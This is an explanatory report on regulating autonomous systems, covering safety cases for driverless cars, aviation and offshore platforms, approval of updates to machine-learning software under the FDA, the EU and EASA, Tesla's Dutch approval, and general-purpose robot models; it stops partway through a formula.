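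Engineers can separately estimate how often a drone gets onto a collision course with a crewed aircraft and how often its avoidance system fails. If such encounters happen once in 100,000 hours and the system fails in one out of 100, a collision would occur about once in 10 million hours. That failure rate could be demonstrated with 300 successful test encounters, if they resemble real ones. But a system that relies on other aircraft broadcasting their positions will fail in every encounter with an aircraft that doesn't broadcast.

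The Part 108 proposal would shift part of that burden to the crewed aircraft. Pilots who don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. The National Agricultural Aviation Association objected in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The objection is strong because a pilot can't give way to a small drone without seeing it first. The FAA responded in January 2026 by reopening public comment on the right-of-way and broadcasting provisions. According to Ryan, the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

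### How much anyone checks a declaration

For flights within the pilot's sight at levels I and II, a European authority may authorize the operation after checking only a table in which the operator states how it meets each requirement, without seeing the operations manual. EASA says the operator must have the evidence in every case, and the authority can ask for it later. EASA also reserves the closest checks for the riskiest flights, which is reasonable if the flights' risk is classified correctly.

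Since 2004 the FAA has let makers of light-sport aircraft, which are small planes for recreational pilots, declare that their designs meet industry standards. When the agency visited a sample of these companies, it found that most could not fully substantiate their declarations, and in 2012 it said it should reconsider its policy of relying on them. This doesn't show that the planes were unsafe, but it suggests that under Part 108 the FAA would need to inspect some manufacturers without waiting for their drones to crash. The proposed duty to report every loss of control would help the agency choose which manufacturers to inspect, but only after their drones are in service.

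## Safety cases: a written argument that the system is safe

By the time a company wants to launch a robotaxi, it has failure calculations for the brakes, thousands of simulated runs, test miles and a list of operating limits. A safety case explains in writing why this evidence, taken together, shows that the car is safe. In 2026 both California and the United Nations vehicle forum made safety cases part of their rules for driverless cars.

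### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has five parts:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops in time for a pedestrian at night".
- Evidence is any test result, calculation, inspection or record that bears on a claim.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove.
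- Counter-evidence is anything that counts against a claim. The company has to answer it, change the system or give up the claim.

The main claim is usually too broad to test, so the company splits it into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence. The case can be wrong because one of the narrower claims is false, or because they are all true but don't prove the main claim.

### A small case: pedestrians at night

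Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis after dark on lit city streets, in dry or wet weather, at up to 50 km/h. Its main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in these conditions. A much simplified safety case might look like this.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian far enough away to stop | Stopping calculation and 300 track runs with a dummy | Streetlights work, and real pedestrians are as visible as the dummy | Test drivers twice took over for people crouching beside parked cars |
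| It then brakes or gives way | Simulations of people who cross, hesitate or turn back | Real people move like the simulated ones | The software misjudges someone pushing a bicycle |
| If a sensor fails, the car notices and pulls over | Tests with deliberately broken sensors | No single fault disables both kinds of sensor | Mud covers both at once |
| The company will notice if any of this stops being true | Monitoring of the fleet | The cars' logs record close calls | A pedestrian whom the car never detected leaves no entry |

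At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 meters per second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 31 meters.

On the track, the camera and the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, each detected the pedestrian dummy at 40 meters in all 300 runs. By the rule of three (3 ÷ 300), each sensor could still miss up to 1% of such pedestrians. The company argues that both would miss the same person only 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. If the fleet meets 10,000 people in its path after dark each year, then at that rate both sensors would miss about one of them a year at 40 meters.

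The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that one pedestrian in 20 wears a black coat that reflects little visible light and little laser light, and that each sensor misses 20% of these people and nobody else. Each sensor still misses 1% of pedestrians overall, but both now miss

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

of them, which is 20 people a year. The car may detect some of them later and slow down, but the risk is far higher than the company calculated. All of the track results remain correct. The mistake is in the argument, and more runs with a dummy in a gray jacket would not reveal it.

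Once the company knows about the coats, it can add a thermal camera or lower the car's speed, since at 30 km/h the car needs only about 13 meters to stop. The company can also narrow the claim, but a claim that leaves out people in black coats would be hard to defend for a car that drives on city streets.

A safety case can also have a gap between two claims. The sensors of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg first registered her 5.6 seconds before impact, so a claim about detection distance would have been true that night, but the software then failed to track her. A safety case that assumes working streetlights also needs evidence that the cars recognize an unlit street and leave it safely, because the lights could go out in a blackout like San Francisco's in December 2025.

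### From oil platforms to driverless cars

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators show the regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each platform. Under British regulations of 1992, an operator could not run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

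Britain also began requiring safety cases for its railways in 1994, when the government was splitting them among many private companies. In 2006 it replaced the railway safety cases with certificates based mainly on each company's safety management system. The Ministry of Defence required safety cases for military equipment, and its standard specifies an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

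UL 4600, published in 2020 by the American standards organization UL, adapted the method to autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists the topics a safety case must address, along with many mistakes engineers have made before, and calls for an independent assessment of the case. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test.

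UL 4600 also calls for companies to attach measurements to their claims and keep taking them after launch. In the pedestrian example, the company could count how often its cars first detect someone at less than 31 meters. Suppose the claim allows one late detection in 1,000 and the fleet records 12 in 5,000. If the claim were true, 12 or more would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so the company has good reason to reject the claim before anyone is hurt. The count leaves out anyone the cars never detected.

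Waymo and the trucking company Aurora have both described their safety cases in public. Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo explained the company's method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). They sort hazards into those from the system's design, its driving behavior, and its daily operation, and separately assess how credible each piece of evidence is. The paper does not include the full safety case, so outsiders can't check the argument against the data.

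Aurora published the outline of its safety case in 2021. Its top claim is that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by five claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In April 2025 Aurora declared the case complete for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and began running them. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, citing prototype parts. Aurora did so, but said the trucks did not need one. Texas did not yet require a permit, so Aurora itself had decided that its case was good enough, and PACCAR, a business partner, was the only outside party to get a change.

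### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN forum adopted two sets of rules on June 24, 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval and covers vehicles including cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries that apply it recognize one another's approvals, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The other set, a global technical regulation, contains the same technical requirements for countries to write into their own law.

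Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case and a safety management system. The manufacturer has to:

- demonstrate that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk
- run a safety management system that covers the system's whole life and passes an audit
- present a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road trials
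- fit a recorder that stores safety data
- monitor the vehicles in service and report on them

The US consumer organization Consumer Reports (2026) wrote in a comment to NHTSA that the draft had three kinds of in-service reports: quick notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

Japan's delegate, co-chair of the group that wrote the drafts, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, calls this a "safety assurance" approach.

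A few provisions in the draft were worded much more strictly. One was that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers, told NHTSA that no driving system can guarantee this, because something may block a sensor or another road user may act unpredictably. Another would require a vehicle to stay stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This would have forbidden the maneuver in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The Alliance objected that an agent may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States.

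Under mutual recognition, one authority's assessment of a safety case can open the market in many countries, so that authority's competence is very important. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland's delegate asked at a January meeting whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it. If some authorities assess safety cases less carefully than others, manufacturers will have a reason to apply to the less careful ones.

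A country that finds it cannot incorporate the global regulation into its own law must tell the forum why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

### California's description of a safety case

Before a company can deploy autonomous vehicles in California, it must submit a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and a description of the evidence. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* names five areas the case must cover: functional safety, safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. To expand its permit later, the company must submit an updated description.

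The California DMV explains that artificial intelligence safety is on the list because machine learning creates its own risks. For example, software that learned to recognize pedestrians mostly from daytime images may do worse at night, even when no part has failed and no programmer has made a mistake.

The department does not prescribe a standard for the safety case because it found that no single standard covers automated driving. It also dropped the word "completed" from its definition, since a manufacturer has to keep refining the case as the system changes. It does not ask for all the evidence, which it says may be "highly technical and voluminous".

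That last choice keeps the file readable, but the review then depends on the reviewer asking good questions. In the pedestrian example, a description could accurately state that both sensors detected the dummy in every run. The multiplication would look sound to a reviewer who didn't ask what the dummy was wearing.

### The British act and two American bills

Parliament passed the UK's Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. The government aims to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. Ministers will authorize a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, which the act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must also write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

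The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case. The act leaves the details of the application to regulations, but it makes it a crime to give the government false safety information or to withhold safety information from it. The prison term is up to 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This would give an engineer who knew about the black coats a strong reason to include them in the file.

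The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would forbid the sale of an automated driving system without a safety case. The case would have to cover, among other things, the hardware and software, the operational design domain, the hazard analyses and the company's criteria for acceptable performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as responding to school buses and emergency crews. The bill would require a final federal standard by September 30, 2027, with a case for each version of the system. The manufacturer would have to give NHTSA the case on request.

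The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transportation bill, would require safety cases for automated trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that manufacturers would certify their own vehicles and would have to argue that they provide "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with human-driven ones. Showing this is different from showing an absence of unreasonable risk. A company could in principle test the claim with crash rates, given enough miles, but the baseline would be actual commercial driving, including by tired drivers.

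Neither bill has become law. A House committee approved BUILD America 250 by 62 votes to 2 on May 22, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that headline, the full House had not debated or voted on the bill by early November, and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress meets in January, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Bills not passed by then lapse. Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee, wants to use the text as a starting point next year. As of June, the committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act had not reached bipartisan agreement on it (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

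The rules and bills compare as follows.

| Rule or bill | Stage | Who reads the case | Who may reject it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted June 2026 | The approval authority to which the manufacturer applies | That authority, if the manufacturer has not shown that the system is free of unreasonable risk |
| California | Adopted April 2026 | The DMV, which sees a description and may consult experts | The DMV, if it is not satisfied that the vehicles are safe to operate on public roads |
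| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024, detailed rules pending | The government, if the regulations follow the Law Commissions | Ministers, if the vehicle cannot drive itself safely and legally |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Not passed | NHTSA, if it asks | No approval before sale; NHTSA could act if the case lacked required content |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Not passed by the House | No outside reader required before the manufacturer certifies | No approval before sale; how the government would judge a weak case is unsettled |

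The SELF DRIVE Act asks for claims and evidence that support "the conclusion of the manufacturer" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In court, this wording could let NHTSA object fairly easily to a missing hazard analysis but make it harder to object to an unconvincing one, unless the agency could also show that the vehicle had a defect.

### Nimrod and the risk of arguing toward an answer

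Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed test can cover software that changes every few weeks and drives on many kinds of street. A safety case, they say, requires a company to explain its own system, including hazards that no regulator has thought of. Even Consumer Reports, which wants much tougher federal rules, sees value in a case that a company must keep valid as its software and operating area change.

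The same freedom lets a company start from the answer it wants and collect support for it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The plane had a safety case, which the defense company BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

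The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review of the accident, published in 2009. He found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case described fuel leaks in the relevant area as improbable, although the fleet had averaged roughly 40 leaks a year. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

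Driverless car companies could make the same mistake. After hundreds of millions of good miles, engineers have excellent reason to believe their fleet is safe, so they might skim the safety case for the next release. The Nimrod's 30 years of service were also real evidence of safety, but they could not show that a hot pipe near a possible fuel leak was harmless.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and wanted them to be short and written by people close to the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers should try to show how a system could be dangerous, because people asked to prove it safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An engineer asked to find pedestrians that both sensors miss will probably think of black coats sooner than one asked to show that the sensors are independent.

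Outside review can catch such errors. Consumer Reports wants any federal system to include it, and warns that without it safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The warning was about a possible US version of the UN rules, but it also applies to both bills.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside review would help much. It argues that rules about a company's internal processes depend on personal judgment, whoever reviews them, and that third parties may lack the technical capacity to assess an automated driving system (ADS) in complex traffic. The Alliance represents companies that would have to pay for these reviews and open their files. Still, the QinetiQ episode shows that an independent reviewer's endorsement can provide very little assurance. That is a stronger reason to train reviewers and require them to read the evidence than to leave the review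 to the manufacturer alone.

### Whether safety cases reduce harm

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. When Leveson looked for it in 2011, she found that almost everything written about safety cases gave opinions or advice on how to prepare one, with no data on whether they work.

The British offshore industry has the longest record. Serious leaks of oil and gas fell substantially in the two decades after the 1992 regulations. But the government had also required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines after Piper Alpha, and companies had their own reasons to avoid another such disaster. Every platform needed a safety case, so researchers can't compare them with similar platforms that had none. The effect of safety cases on the railways is also hard to isolate, because Britain changed the railways' ownership and much of their equipment in the same years.

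None of this shows that safety cases don't work. But regulators that require them are relying on individual stories and the plausible idea that writing out the reasoning exposes its gaps. The Nimrod example supports that idea only indirectly, because its lesson is about what a better safety case would have found. Driverless cars could eventually provide better evidence if regulators recorded which weaknesses their reviewers found, what the companies changed, and which later failures the safety cases had missed.

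### The American demand for objective standards

US law requires vehicle standards to be objective. This already limits how NHTSA can write tests, and it is an even bigger obstacle for safety cases. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a standard for airbags and similar equipment because the specifications for the crash test dummy left too much room for variation. By that reasoning, a standard that depends on whether an argument is convincing looks hard to defend.

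The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported the adoption of the UN rules but raises this objection to them. It says that requiring a safety case and a management system regulates how a company works, whereas federal standards regulate how a vehicle performs, and that nobody can yet measure whether a system drives as well as a competent and careful human. It suggests that NHTSA put any paperwork and reporting duties into ordinary regulations and keep the standards for things it can test.

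Consumer Reports, one of carmakers' main critics, agrees with them that the human benchmark is too vague. It thinks the benchmark needs objective criteria, because without them manufacturers cannot certify compliance and NHTSA cannot check it. The two sides disagree about who should examine the parts of the safety case that cannot be quantified.

Congress could settle the legal conflict by requiring safety cases, as both bills would. The SELF DRIVE Act would let NHTSA set "objective content requirements", in an attempt to stay close to the existing system. The agency could then check whether a safety case contains a hazard analysis, test results and acceptance criteria, but the flawed pedestrian case would pass that check because it contains all three.

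*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish the agency's planned requirements for driving behavior before President Trump's term ends. The agency could write a test in which a car must stop at night for a dummy in a black coat, and any laboratory could repeat it. But the agency would first have to learn from a safety case, a recall or a death that a pedestrian's coat can affect whether the car stops.

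## Approving learned components and software updates

If the robotaxi company in the last example retrains its software to recognize pedestrians in black coats, the new version may also respond differently to cyclists, wheelchairs and wet roads, because training adjusts millions of numbers inside the model at once. Engineers therefore have to test everything again, whereas after changing a line of ordinary code they can often work out which functions depend on it.

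An update can improve a system's average score and still make it worse for some people. On 10,000 test images of pedestrians, the old version might miss 500 people and the new one 400, a fifth fewer. But the update may have fixed 250 misses and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new misses are people in wheelchairs, the cars are now more dangerous for wheelchair users, even though they are safer on average.

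The whole fleet may also receive the new version within days. If the company drives it for 20,000 miles without a serious error, the rule of three implies that it could still make one about every 6,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 300,000 miles and make about 45 serious errors on the first day. If the company starts with 30 cars, the same rate would produce about one serious error every two days, which leaves time to withdraw the update.

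These examples involve a frozen model, whose learned parameters stay fixed between releases. Its test results remain valid until the company replaces it, if the conditions of use stay the same. A model that keeps learning in use is harder to approve. Two surgical robots that leave the factory identical could behave differently after a year with different surgeons, and neither would match the version the regulator reviewed. Most deployed machine learning systems are frozen, according to the testing company Intertek (2025).

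### The FDA approves planned changes in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Getting one is slow for software that improves every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and in December 2024 the agency finalized guidance on such plans for AI software.

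Take a surgical robot whose software outlines the bile duct on the surgeon's screen. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The company lists the changes it plans, such as retraining on video from more hospitals or supporting a new camera.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results that count as a pass, and the way users will learn of the update.
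3. It assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. The company later retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company documents the results and releases it without another application.

A change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The device must also keep its intended use, so an update can't turn software that outlines the duct into software that selects where to cut.

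The FDA therefore approves a method for producing later versions, and may never examine those versions itself. The company has to set the pass mark before it knows the results, which makes a bad result harder to excuse. But reusing the same test data can still make a model look better than it is. Suppose the company trains 20 candidate models that each find the duct in 95% of cases, and tests them all on the same 500 videos. If their mistakes are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 96.8% on average, just by luck. To prevent this, the plan needs fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts.

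Congress did prevent one way the drift described earlier for surgical robots could occur. A competitor that uses such a device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the original manufacturer later changed under the plan.

### California reviews changes to the permit

California lists seven kinds of change for which a company must apply to amend its deployment permit. The application is called an "operational parameters amendment", and the California DMV requires the company to submit:

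- a description of an updated safety case, with data from road tests or simulation
- at least 25,000 further test miles for cars, 10,000 for low-speed vehicles or 250,000 for heavy trucks
- proof that it has notified the local authorities in writing

Truck makers may drive up to 200,000 of their miles in other states.

The 25,000 miles are half the original minimum for each phase of testing. Completing them without a crash would rule out only crash rates more than about 60 times the human rate, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

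The state ties these duties to the permit's operating parameters rather than to every software release. A company that retrains its model but keeps driving the same streets under the same conditions may therefore not need an amendment, even though the new model could behave quite differently. NHTSA's expandable authorization for Zoox at least requires the company to report major software releases.

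California also treats outdated software as a hazard. Manufacturers must certify that they will provide updates at least once a year, or as necessary to improve safety, and in time for any change in traffic law. If a private owner hasn't installed an available update, the manufacturer must keep the car from driving itself on public roads. The rule makes sense when a car's software predates a new traffic law, but it also means that a faulty update soon reaches every owner.

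### The EU rule on learned safety functions

The consolidated text of the EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a notified body to assess machines whose safety functions are performed by machine learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving" behavior. This requirement applies from January 20, 2027.

A warehouse robot with a neural network for a route planner falls outside the rule if an ordinary scanner stops the robot when someone comes near. If the robot relies on a learned model to recognize the person, the rule may apply. The manufacturer then has to:

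1. Assess the risks, including those from planned software updates and from any intended change in the machine's behavior over its life.
2. Have a notified body examine the learned safety system. In *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery limits this examination to the embedded system, so it doesn't extend to the rest of the machine.
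3. Keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and make it possible to correct the machine at all times.
4. Enable the machine to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. A log of safety software versions has to go back five years.

The third duty suits a robot that carries shelves along fixed aisles. But as Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, users of more flexible robots often choose the tasks and places themselves, and they may change both from day to day. He leaves this problem to future technical standards.

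A later update requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An update that makes a camera slightly worse at recognizing people, but requires no new guard, seems to fall outside this definition. A manufacturer with a notified body's certificate still has to tell that body about changes that could affect compliance, but a manufacturer that assessed its own machine has no such outside check.

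### Does a frozen network "evolve"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Many manufacturers need to know whether the phrase covers a network they train in the factory and then freeze, or only one that changes after sale.

The ordinary meaning of the words favors the narrower reading, since a frozen network doesn't evolve. The regulation also supports this reading by referring to a machine's "learning phase" and requiring manufacturers to assess the "intended evolution" of its behavior over its life. The preamble to the European Union's original *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions".

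Intertek argues for the broader reading, that the law is concerned with what a system can do as a result of learning, whenever the learning took place. A frozen network would therefore count. The company names no authority that has adopted this view, and it sells testing and certification. The preamble gives the argument some support, because lawmakers justified outside assessment by pointing to "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four. The exclusion also has two parts, and although a frozen network may be incapable of further learning, nobody "programmed" it to carry out certain functions in the usual sense.

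The narrower reading fits the regulation's wording better, although the broader one better fits the reasons for that wording. In April 2026, the Commission confirmed that its planned guide to the regulation would be "purely supportive and non-binding", according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the group approved four chapters on November 5, but that the editors had not agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. Manufacturers may have to choose a reading before the guide provides one, and a court could later reject their choice.

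A company that sells a camera with a frozen person-detecting network may need a notified body under either reading, because the regulation separately lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Makers of these devices can assess them without a notified body only if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and the Commission is still working out which existing standards fall short on AI. The dispute matters most to a robot maker that builds such a network into its own machine and doesn't sell it separately.

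### The AI Act no longer covers machinery directly

The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for these systems on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements apply to high-risk systems, and the Act classified an AI safety component as high-risk if the machinery law required outside assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" would therefore have affected both laws.

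EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to remove machinery from the AI Act's high-risk regime. Parliament approved the package in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI requirements into the machinery regulation. Notified bodies had agreed in 2025, before the change, on advice to check AI systems in machinery against the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

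Lawmakers wanted to avoid making companies comply with two overlapping laws. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation that the change leaves a gap of up to two years in workers' legal protection. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can't create a protection missing from the law.

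They overstate the gap when they write that the machinery regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because it requires outside assessment and decision records for self-evolving safety systems. They are right about training data, though, because the regulation has no detailed rules on whether a manufacturer's data include enough people in dark clothing or crouching behind boxes. If the narrower reading of "self-evolving" prevails, the maker of the forklift's frozen network may not have to keep the decision records either.

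### Aviation's methods for trained models

Engineers who certify aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, and then test that code. A network that recognizes runways has no particular line of code for recognizing a runway. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA set out a substitute called "learning assurance". For a runway camera it would work roughly as follows:

1. Define the conditions in which the model will work, such as daylight, certain approach angles and a minimum visibility.
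2. Show that the training and test data represent those conditions, including rare combinations.
3. Document the training, and measure performance on data that the model has not seen.
4. Test the model again on the aircraft's own computer, since converting it to run there can alter its output.
5. Monitor whether conditions in service still match those in the first step.

The paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval, and it excludes systems that act without human oversight. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications.

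The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, also from 2024, distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. The agency plans to gain experience with low-risk uses before moving to riskier ones. The standards organizations SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft. Neither the concept paper nor the roadmap is a binding rule.

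Aviation's safety targets are hard to demonstrate by testing a learned model. Processing three million representative images without an error would show that the model's error rate is no more than about one in a million. Consecutive video frames hardly count as separate tests because they show nearly the same scene. If a function's failure could destroy an airliner, designers would still need a conventional backup or a monitor that catches the model's mistakes.

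The four approaches differ most clearly when a company retrains a frozen model on new data but doesn't change the machine's task or place of use.

| Rules | What happens before release |
|---|---|
| FDA | No new application if the approved plan covers the change and the new version passes the agreed tests |
| California | Probably no permit amendment; the company does its own validation |
| EU machinery regulation | The notified body reviews the change if it has certified the learned safety function and the change could affect compliance; otherwise the manufacturer decides |
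| Aviation, under EASA's proposed approach | The developer repeats the affected verification, and the authority approves major changes |

Only the FDA has a company commit, in its application for the first version, to the criteria that future versions must pass. This works if the company can say in advance what will change and how to measure it, as the maker of software that outlines one organ usually can.

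### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Many driverless cars use separate programs to perceive the road, predict what others will do and plan a path. In an end-to-end system, one large network turns camera images into steering and speed. Tesla adopted this design for city streets in early 2024. Tesla's system is probably the approved system most similar to a robot run by a foundation model, because engineers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for each situation.

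In April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on highways and city streets, but a driver must watch the road and remain responsible. Tesla applied under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention. For functions the regulation did not yet allow, Tesla used an EU exemption for new technology, which requires the applicant to show at least an equivalent level of safety. An approval under this exemption is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states may accept it, but EU-wide use requires a Commission decision after a vote of member states.

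The RDW said it had studied and tested the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. Tesla had earlier reported more than a million kilometers of its own testing in 17 European countries. Type-approval files are confidential, so outsiders can't see which situations the RDW tested or how often the driver had to step in.

The approval depends heavily on the driver who supervises the software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000 of these mistakes. The car and driver together then fail once in a million miles, and without the driver the car would fail a thousand times as often. An authority can therefore reasonably approve the combination on evidence that would be far too weak for the software alone.

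Better software can also make the driver less attentive. If the software's mistakes become ten times rarer but the driver, now bored, misses one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, a missed mistake still occurs once in a million miles. The RDW therefore had to consider the driver's attention as well as the network's driving, and a camera that watches the driver's eyes can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road.

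In October 2025 the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's driver-assistance system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. The reports suggest that drivers don't catch all of the network's dangerous errors, but they don't give a rate to compare with ordinary driving.

Under UN Regulation 156, a carmaker must have an audited process for managing software updates. Before each release, it must determine whether the update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, ask for an extension of the approval. Such an effect is difficult to rule out for an end-to-end network, because retraining can change how the car behaves in any situation.

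Tesla's unsupervised cars in Austin run on related software, but they set no precedent for regulators because Texas let the service start without first examining the software.

### What authorities have asked of Wayve

Wayve, a London company, also builds its driving software around one large network. Nissan plans to start selling cars that use Wayve's software under a driver's supervision in its 2027 fiscal year. Wayve has tested in Britain for years under a government code of practice, which calls for a safety case, a data recorder for investigators, and a trained safety driver or operator who can take control at any time. The same provisions apply to end-to-end networks as to any other automated system.

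Wayve and Uber have also announced plans for driverless rides in London, where the requirements are different. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a company can apply for a permit to carry passengers. Transport for London, the local taxi licensing authority, must consent if the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, and ministers must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities. The permit holder must publish reports on the service, including how it protects passengers and serves disabled people. These conditions mostly concern the service, so the evidence about the network's driving has to come from the safety case. Years of trials with safety drivers can support that case only if Wayve can show what the car would have done each time a driver took over.

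## General-purpose robots: how they work, how they are tested and what rules they meet

General-purpose robots are run by vision-language-action models. These work much like Tesla's end-to-end network, but they control arms, hands and wheels or legs, and they also take an instruction in words. A current example is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026.

### From an instruction to a movement

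Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot on wheels to clean the kitchen. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A planning model turns the instruction into a smaller one, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can add pictures of what the cameras should see once the robot has done this. It makes new ones at least every four seconds.
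3. The main model takes in up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the pictures.
4. A smaller network inside the model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five rounds until they form a plausible movement of 50 steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, so this is one second of motion.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and the model then produces a new movement from fresh images.

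The robot therefore commits itself for only a third to half a second at a time.

Training starts from a model that has already learned to connect pictures and words, in this case Google's Gemma 3. Engineers then feed it recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by people, and adjust its roughly five billion parameters to raise the average of

log π(*a* | *o*, *c*).

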